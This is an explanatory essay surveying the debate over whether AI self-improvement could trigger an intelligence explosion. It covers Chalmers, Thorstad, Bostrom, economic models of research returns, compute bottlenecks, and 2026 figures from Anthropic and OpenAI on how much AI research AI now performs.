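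The answer succeeds against Hutter's stretched chess scale, but it leaves much unresolved, because people are much better at ranking minds by intuition than at judging the distance between them. Everyone agrees that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but few people have an intuition about whether he was fifty times or five million times more intelligent.

The problem arises even in chess, where experts agree on who is better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a measure that gives the odds of one player beating another. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves linearly if measured by its rating and exponentially if measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. Both measures are sensible, and neither was designed for the debate about the singularity.

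Hutter also describes a general measure of intelligence that he considers the most comprehensive so far. It averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, giving simpler environments more weight. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer could run it. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that scores above 0.01 can never become a hundred times more intelligent on this scale. Hutter says that, taken at face value, this bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But among agents close to the top, he says, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power. He doubts that people are near the top, though he cannot rule it out.

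Under a more radical measure of intelligence, even the first step is impossible. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the largest computable ordinals they know, where ordinals are numbers that continue the sequence of counting numbers past infinity. The paper argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the other's code and knows that whatever the other machine knows is true. The designer can then work out an ordinal larger than any its creation knows, so the creation must be less intelligent, or in Chalmers's terms, G′ is always lower than G. A descending sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps, so a line of machines that each design the next cannot continue forever. The paper allows an exception for designers who collaborate.

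The weak point is the assumption that designers fully understand what they build. The result may hold for such designers, but people already build machines they do not fully understand. Engineers who train a neural network do not know in advance what it will learn, and they have no proof that everything it learns is true.

Rescaling does not change whether some later generation of machines can do a century of science in a week, so the choice of scale damages the proof more than the prediction. Evidence for proportional growth on one scale may not be evidence for it on another, and critics who point to diminishing returns face the same difficulty. One way to avoid this is to measure a capacity that has a natural unit, such as the number of programming jobs of a given kind that a system completes in a day. The conclusion would then be clearer but much narrower. It would leave open whether greater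 programming ability would bring the other abilities people care about.

### The evidence from Turing

Chalmers gives little direct support for the proportionality thesis. He thinks a 10% gain in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. As an example, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He describes the difference in their design ability as fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

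Besides giving five general reasons for doubting fast growth, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) made two main objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. One is that it comes from a single, very favourable moment, since Turing worked when computing had barely begun and the easiest discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that a slightly better designer made a huge difference in the 1940s and still expect the returns to shrink later. The thesis requires that returns not shrink over a long series of generations, and a case from the very beginning can't establish that.

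Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. If so, the example suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability, which is one of the ways Chalmers himself says the thesis could fail.

Chalmers could avoid this by letting G stand for design ability throughout, as his formal version permits. But then the example would have to show that a designer slightly better than average created a system that was a much better designer. Thorstad questions whether Turing's machines could design anything, and whether Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. We judge Turing's ability largely by what he designed, and by that standard he was far ahead of almost everyone.

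The AI researcher Toby Walsh had made a similar complaint. In a passage quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he argues that the idea of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. His example is Chalmers's remark that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. This is a poor example, because in that remark people do the improving, and Chalmers is defending the step from human-level AI to AI+. Walsh's distinction applies to the amplification premise, which requires the machine to improve on itself. A system might be superb at chess, medicine or law without being any better than its makers at building its successor.

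Recent AI research offers more data than a single historical case, but the data don't quite measure what the thesis is about. Scaling laws describe how a neural network's prediction error falls as its parameters, training data or computing power increase. In a footnote, Thorstad says that by leading estimates the improvement is less than proportional to the increase in these inputs. If error is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.05, for example, doubling the computing power cuts the error by only about 3%.

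Computing power is different from a designer's intelligence, and a small fall in prediction error might bring a large or a small gain in ability, depending on the task and the scale. To test the thesis directly, researchers would have to compare how well AI systems of different ability design other AI systems.

### McDermott's shrinking steps

McDermott (2012), in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, objected that the argument is unsound because the increases in intelligence from one machine to the next might shrink exponentially. Their total would then approach a limit, as in the series that levels off at 1.21. Walsh also wrote that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still have bounded intelligence.

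Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. A machine counts as the next generation only if it surpasses its maker by at least δ, so a series of ever smaller steps is not a series of generations in the required sense. Chalmers is right, so McDermott's objection does not show that the induction is invalid. But the definition does not show that machines will keep improving by at least δ. The steps could shrink as McDermott described, which would make the argument's second premise false, and Chalmers agrees that a critic may question that premise.

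McDermott argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that amplification does not depend on any single method, because he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better ones. His original paper had contrasted hill-climbing, which makes one small improvement after another and may get stuck on a minor peak, with what he calls hill-leaping, which goes straight to a promising kind of design some distance away. Chalmers also thinks getting stuck is less likely because the space of possible minds has so many dimensions, and therefore so many paths through it, though he allows that some regions may be out of reach by either method.

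Human engineers do leap in this way, so the idea is reasonable. But a designer needs ability to find a good design to leap to, and the search may get harder as designs improve. The thesis holds if each generation can search further than the last in proportion to its intelligence. Hill-leaping helps explain how that could happen, but Chalmers gives no separate evidence that it would.

McDermott and Chalmers were closer on whether better minds are possible. McDermott thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible, and Chalmers thought it would be surprising if the two were even close. That seems right, since we have no reason to think evolution stopped near the maximum. But this only means that minds smarter than ours are possible. The gains could shrink long before machines had covered much of the distance to the maximum.

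### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers that his reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers wrote out the argument as a possible parody of Good's. In it, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, who could produce better ones still, and the result would be a "teaching explosion".

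Hardly anyone will believe this, yet it has the same form as Good's argument. Some assumption about teaching must therefore be wrong, and Chalmers suggests two possibilities. We may be unable to produce a superteacher, since ordinary teacher training does not obviously extend that far. And a teacher who is 10% better than another will not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better teachers. Even if the early gains are real, the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. These possibilities correspond to the two conditions on G, that people can build something better than themselves and that the percentage gain does not fall.

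Designing AI differs from teaching in ways that may matter, so the parody does not refute the argument about machines. A designer can change a machine's architecture, memory and hardware, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain. Engineers can also copy a finished program instead of starting again each time, as a teacher must with each pupil. These differences make it more plausible that machines would satisfy the conditions, but they do not establish how much better each generation would be. The parody does show that Good's definition and the remark that designing machines is an intellectual activity cannot justify his "unquestionably".

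In 2012, Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis or the structure of the space of possible intelligences, because he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on them. This was slightly unfair to Hutter, who had asked in his reply whether intelligence has an upper bound and how the choice of scale affects the answer. But Hutter did not examine whether a better designer builds proportionately better designers, and Chalmers himself had written only a few sentences on the evidence for that thesis.

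### Speed and numbers instead of intelligence

Chalmers has a fallback argument in case the thesis fails. Even if our minds are close to the best that any algorithm can achieve, machines might run much faster than brains and exist in very large numbers. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. Chalmers thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, though perhaps not as far as we are beyond a mouse. The difference would be greater if the machines were also somewhat more intelligent than people.

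This would not be an intelligence explosion as Chalmers defines it, because he does not count speed as intelligence. He claims only that it would come close to one. For many practical purposes, the difference may not matter. A government would still have reason to worry about a rival with a million tireless engineers working at a thousand times human speed, even if none of them was smarter than a person.

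Hutter nevertheless gives good reasons to doubt that speed and numbers can fully replace intelligence. He observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms and not merely faster. If he is right, a dog that thought a million times faster would still not understand algebra, and Chalmers's comparison overstates how much speed resembles intelligence. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part.

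Hutter points out that if an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations for each hour of thought. The extra thinking should improve its decisions, but perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. To match five years of the Manhattan Project in one second, a team as large as the original would have to think roughly 160 million times as fast as people do. It could do the calculations at that speed, but the original project also had to build huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have shortened physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

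## What decides whether the growth speeds up or dies out

The best-known argument for runaway growth ignores delays such as waiting for concrete to set. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that research how to make computers faster and then run on the improved computers. Yudkowsky published a similar argument in 1996. Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years, so if machines that think at human speed took over, their first doubling would also take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to 4, they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years.

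This is a speed explosion, because the machines get faster without getting more intelligent. A person can take it seriously without believing that speed will become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that people who use such models generally expect reality to depart from them before the date when that would happen. They claim only that the model might fit well for a while, and that a great deal could happen in that time.

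The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that the argument still works if speed doesn't double with every generation, for example if the nth generation of machines runs n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first generation's time, which adds up to about 1.6 times that length. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, and the machines never reach infinite speed.

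Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. If each generation needs a new chip that spends at least a month in the factory, a century has room for at most 1,200 generations, however fast the designers think, and 1,200 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth could still be extremely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course in which growth accelerates while machines remove human delays. Once the remaining delays can't get any shorter, growth continues at a very high but steady percentage rate, and it finally levels off.

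Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the same two factors, the return on each round and the length of a round, with the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in 1942. The return is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and the reaction grows when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

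Yudkowsky used the comparison with uranium to sort opinions about what happens when a machine reinvests its intelligence in improving itself, not to argue that AI resembles uranium. If the return is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", as might happen if each further gain took exponentially more work. A return slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion", which would resemble ordinary economic growth but faster. A return well above 1 with short rounds of reinvestment gives an explosion. Yudkowsky thought high returns more likely, partly because the evolution of human ancestors did not seem to need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in intelligence.

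### Bostrom's growth equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain requires. The equation is close to a definition, so we can't use it to make predictions without specifying how the two quantities change as the system improves.

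Bostrom supposes that people, working at a constant level of effort, have been doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months. The same effort therefore produces ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. The system then starts to contribute design effort too, and contributes more as its intelligence grows. In the version Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

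These figures follow if the system starts by contributing as much effort as the people do, and the people keep working. With the system's starting intelligence and the human effort both set to 1, intelligence I grows at the rate k·I·(1 + I), where k is the rate that gives a doubling every 18 months when people work alone. The first doubling takes less than half of that time because the system does half of the work at the start and a growing share after that. As I grows, the human contribution becomes negligible and the rate approaches k·I², which is hyperbolic growth and would reach infinity on a definite date.

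Faster-than-exponential growth depends on recalcitrance falling. If recalcitrance is constant and the system does all its own design work, the same equation gives only exponential growth. Bostrom based his assumption that recalcitrance falls on Moore's law, the historical doubling of computer hardware roughly every two years, combined with advances in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, since economists estimate that keeping the doublings going took eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that doubling hardware doubles intelligence. He thinks the historical record shows recalcitrance rising.

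Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The makers of the first brain emulation might quickly find ways to simplify it, and an AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long, and he points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever piece of software might produce superintelligence at once, but Thorstad finds no evidence for this.

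### A model of research growth

Most recent writers use a model from the economics of innovation, which treats effort and difficulty separately. Applied to AI software, it looks like this:

Growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing.
- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
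- *λ* (lambda) measures how well research can be divided. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more each improvement slows the next.
- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. Software has nevertheless kept improving rapidly, partly because companies have kept hiring.

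Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes c · A^(λ−β), where c now also covers the stock of chips. If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds more to the research effort than to the difficulty, and growth speeds up. If β is greater, growth slows.

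Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| λ − β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16 days | about 40 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 23 years | about 75 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold in every row. In the top row, the infinitely many doublings that remain would take less than six weeks in total, as in the speed explosion. The middle row, where the percentage gains stay equal forever, resembles the minimum that Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires. In the bottom row, the percentage gains shrink toward zero, although the software never stops improving. A hard limit on improvement, such as the best possible algorithm, would have to come from outside the model.

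Writers often express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. When software and research effort both grow steadily, the extra effort must offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. If software doubled twice while research effort doubled once, r is 2.

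### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Some of Thorstad's general reasons for expecting growth to slow correspond to terms in this model, and others concern factors it leaves out. His most general reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often gives way to slower growth, and he recalls a well-known model from 1960 in which the world's population reached infinity in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it then slowed, and the forecasts he cites have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to start out sceptical, but how sceptical to remain depends on the evidence about AI research itself.

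Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of the research behind Moore's law has fallen eighteen-fold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

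These figures show that β is above zero, which defenders of an intelligence explosion usually accept. Growth dies out only if β is larger than λ, and the semiconductor figures suggest that it is smaller. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while the eighteen-fold increase in effort makes only about four, so r is roughly 5. If chips had been able to do the research on chips, with effort rising in proportion to their power, the fall in productivity would not have prevented acceleration.

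That calculation overstates the case for an explosion, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the economists behind these figures measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If only the supply of researchers grows, r is lower.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks because improving AI involves many steps, including mining materials and building factories. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. But the share they can't speed up could shrink. If machines learn to do 99% of the work, the limit rises to a hundred times faster. Whether bottlenecks stop the growth then depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks.

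The physical constraints he describes mainly affect hardware. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces dangerous heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Many writers now consider an explosion driven by software alone, partly because it would avoid these obstacles. Software has limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research. The low end is a millionfold improvement. This range is a judgment used as an input to the paper's model, not a result of it.

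Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results use Elo ratings, so whether those gains count as linear depends, as before, on the choice of scale. Also, the research-growth model requires only that doubled computing power can run twice as many machines, and that twice as many machines do more research, even if no machine becomes twice as intelligent.

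### A weaker hypothesis that may be nearly as worrying

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies to Thorstad and other recent sceptics. It distinguishes a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Both predict a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but only the strong hypothesis makes the ambitious claims about growth that Thorstad attacks. The paper argues that the weak hypothesis is much better supported and almost as worrying for people who work on AI safety.

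In the bottom row of the example above, λ − β is −0.5 and growth dies out. If the research force suddenly becomes so large when AI takes over that progress is ten times faster than before, the first doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each later doubling still takes longer than the last, but the software completes five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in about 13.5 months instead of 11 years. Because growth slows down the whole time, this is not an intelligence explosion on Thorstad's definition, but a government or a safety team would have only about a year to deal with a decade of change.

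A sudden jump of this kind is plausible if AI systems become as good as expert researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies employ only thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

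Kirk-Giannini and Davidson built their own mathematical model for the strong hypothesis. It includes a number, γ (gamma), for how the supply of AI researchers grows as computing becomes more effective. If γ is 1, doubling effective computing power doubles the supply. In the notation above, R rises as A^γ, and growth accelerates if γλ is greater than β. Their default value of γ is 1.

Critics doubt that copies of one AI are worth as much as the same number of different researchers. People bring different ideas and training to a problem, while identical copies share every blind spot, so a laboratory full of them might be a "groupthink factory". The critics also observe that exponential increases in computing power have tended to improve an AI model's accuracy only linearly.

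Kirk-Giannini answers the point about accuracy by saying that extra copies would work on different tasks in parallel. In response to the lack of variety, he imagines a machine that could duplicate one outstanding engineer. The duplicates would start out alike, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers do anyway. Hiring real people also has a drawback, since a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented ones.

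That is convincing for a few dozen copies but much less so for millions. The problem may concern λ more than γ, though, because it is about how much research a larger workforce gets done rather than whether that workforce exists. Economists estimated λ from groups of human researchers, and nobody has tested whether those estimates hold for near-identical copies.

If numbers can replace quality, and extra researchers always add something, then enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and finds the conclusion implausible. This does not clearly count against an intelligence explosion, because, as Chan and colleagues note, if numbers cannot replace genius, then making AI systems more capable is worth more than it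 is in the usual models.

### Estimates of the returns

Several groups have tried to estimate r, including Epoch AI in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The table gives central estimates for AI research and two related fields. Tadepalli collected most of these estimates.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
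| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts r between 1 and 4 across several fields and concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. These numbers don't support a much stronger conclusion.

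The data are also poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker evidence than most people realize. They measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If the field is defined too narrowly, this measure leaves out people whose work drives progress from outside it, which can make the estimate of r too high or too low.

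Chan and colleagues list other problems with existing estimates of r. The estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. They also come from years when companies were buying vastly more computing power, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from larger machines, which would make r look higher than it is. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look lower.

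Chan and colleagues nevertheless calculated what would happen if the estimates were right. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results over three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and started with a doubling time of 4.5 months for software. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than today.

The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is strange, because the standard model requires λ to be 1 or less to reflect that researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce would increase the pace of research by more than two and a half times. With the same ratio r but λ set to 1, β would be about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The difference is modest, but it shows that people who agree about r can still disagree about how fast an explosion would be.

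Tadepalli thinks a single ratio hides an important difference between two ways AI improves. In his model, research consists of many tasks. AI's *capability* is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its *efficiency* is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency grows, people remain a bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do, as Thorstad would expect. If only capability grows, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks. So both must improve fast enough, and progress on one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

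Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Together they imply that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is only just above 1.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He therefore used estimates from the evaluation organization METR of how long a task, in human working time, AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

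He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. More usefully, the draws show how much the outcome depends on one poorly measured number, the growth rate of efficiency. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

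Even if r is above 1 today, an explosion would require it to stay high for long enough, and past data cannot guarantee that it will. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

### Whether computing power would run short

All these estimates depend on the assumption that adding researchers produces more research. But AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

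In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how far thinking can replace experiments. Extra researchers might design better experiments, or learn as much from small ones as others do from large ones. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, labour and computing can largely replace each other, and an explosion is possible if λ is greater than β, as before. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing limits research however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

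The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations of one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. That value leaves an explosion possible.

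But leading models also became far larger during those years. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as those models, each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

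So the same data support opposite answers, depending on how large experiments need to be. The second answer also relies on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company devoted to research, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though that number is one of the two quantities whose relationship they were trying to measure.

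In the middle case, σ is exactly 1 and each input has a fixed share of the influence on research. If computing accounts for two thirds, doubling the number of researchers has only a third of the effect that the simple model assumes. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Dividing the central values in the table above by three would put them all below the threshold, so this much dependence on computing is enough to turn an apparent explosion into a slowdown.

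Even a firm limit might be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labour and computing are mildly complementary, with σ at about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. This rules out growth that accelerates forever, but it would still fit ten years of progress into four months. The limit would be much lower if labour and computing were more strongly complementary, and Epoch AI, in a passage Davidson quotes, says it knows of no good estimate of how complementary they are.

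More efficient software would not automatically solve the problem. As Chan and colleagues point out, it reduces the compute needed for experiments but also makes the leading models more powerful for the same compute, so the gap between a small experiment and a leading model does not shrink. Researchers would have to get better at using small experiments to predict what will work at full scale. They can already do this to some extent, though a method's success in a small model may be weak evidence that it will work in a very large one.

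Data could run short as well as computing. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in fields such as biology they may need slow and expensive results from the real world. Large training runs can also take three months or more. An AI might improve a finished model repeatedly without starting again, or find ways to train new ones faster, but if training still takes some minimum time, that would limit the speed of growth just as the month in the chip factory does.

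Tadepalli's 49% does not account for such shortages, because he models only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing needed for their experiments or for training new models. Better historical data might not help much, because companies increased their staff and computing power at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

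## How much of AI research AI systems now do

Experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose would show what happens when a laboratory suddenly gains researchers but not chips. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI already does. These figures are the most direct evidence on whether the loop Good described has started, but they measure different things. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much, and even if it does speed up the work, the pace may not keep increasing.

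Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for a chip, show that automating most of a task need not lead to runaway improvement. They have produced nearly all the world's machine code for decades and made programmers much more productive. Programmers also use compilers to write better compilers, but this has not set off an explosion in compiler quality, because a better compiler makes the next one only slightly easier to write.

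### The share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index for its own research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher.

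"Leads" overstates the system's role at AL4, since a person still chooses the task and supervises the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude works at AL5, the level at which Good's machine would have to work to design its successor without help.

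The index also makes the change look more sudden than it may have been. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3, a small improvement by Claude on each could have moved them all to AL4 within a few months. A rise from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A company's models are a weak source of evidence about how much of its work they do, even if nobody intends to exaggerate. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the 26% is the share of work that Claude led, and it would be the same if that work had taken just as long as before.

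OpenAI also announced that month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

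The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, regardless of what they produce. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the number shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's figures on whether agents succeed are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI agent to sort the successes from the failures and left out the uncertain cases, so these numbers also depend on a model's judgment. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

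Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. Its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also says that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgment when choosing goals.

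One of Anthropic's tests, which compared decisions about AI research made by human researchers and by Claude, suggests that AI systems are improving at some kinds of judgment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This result is still compatible with the gap Anthropic describes, because making a good choice in the middle of a project is easier than deciding which project is worth a year's work.

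### How much faster the research goes

Suppose that the shares in Anthropic's index correspond to working time, and that the 26% of the work Claude leads now takes no time. If everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If collaboration also doubled the speed of another 64%, and the last 10% stayed the same, the whole job would take 42% of the old time, so research would go about 2.4 times as fast. These assumptions are invented, but they show why a share cannot be converted into a speed without knowing how much the rest of the work speeds up.

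The bottleneck in research can also shift as AI automates more of the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human reviewers have become the bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

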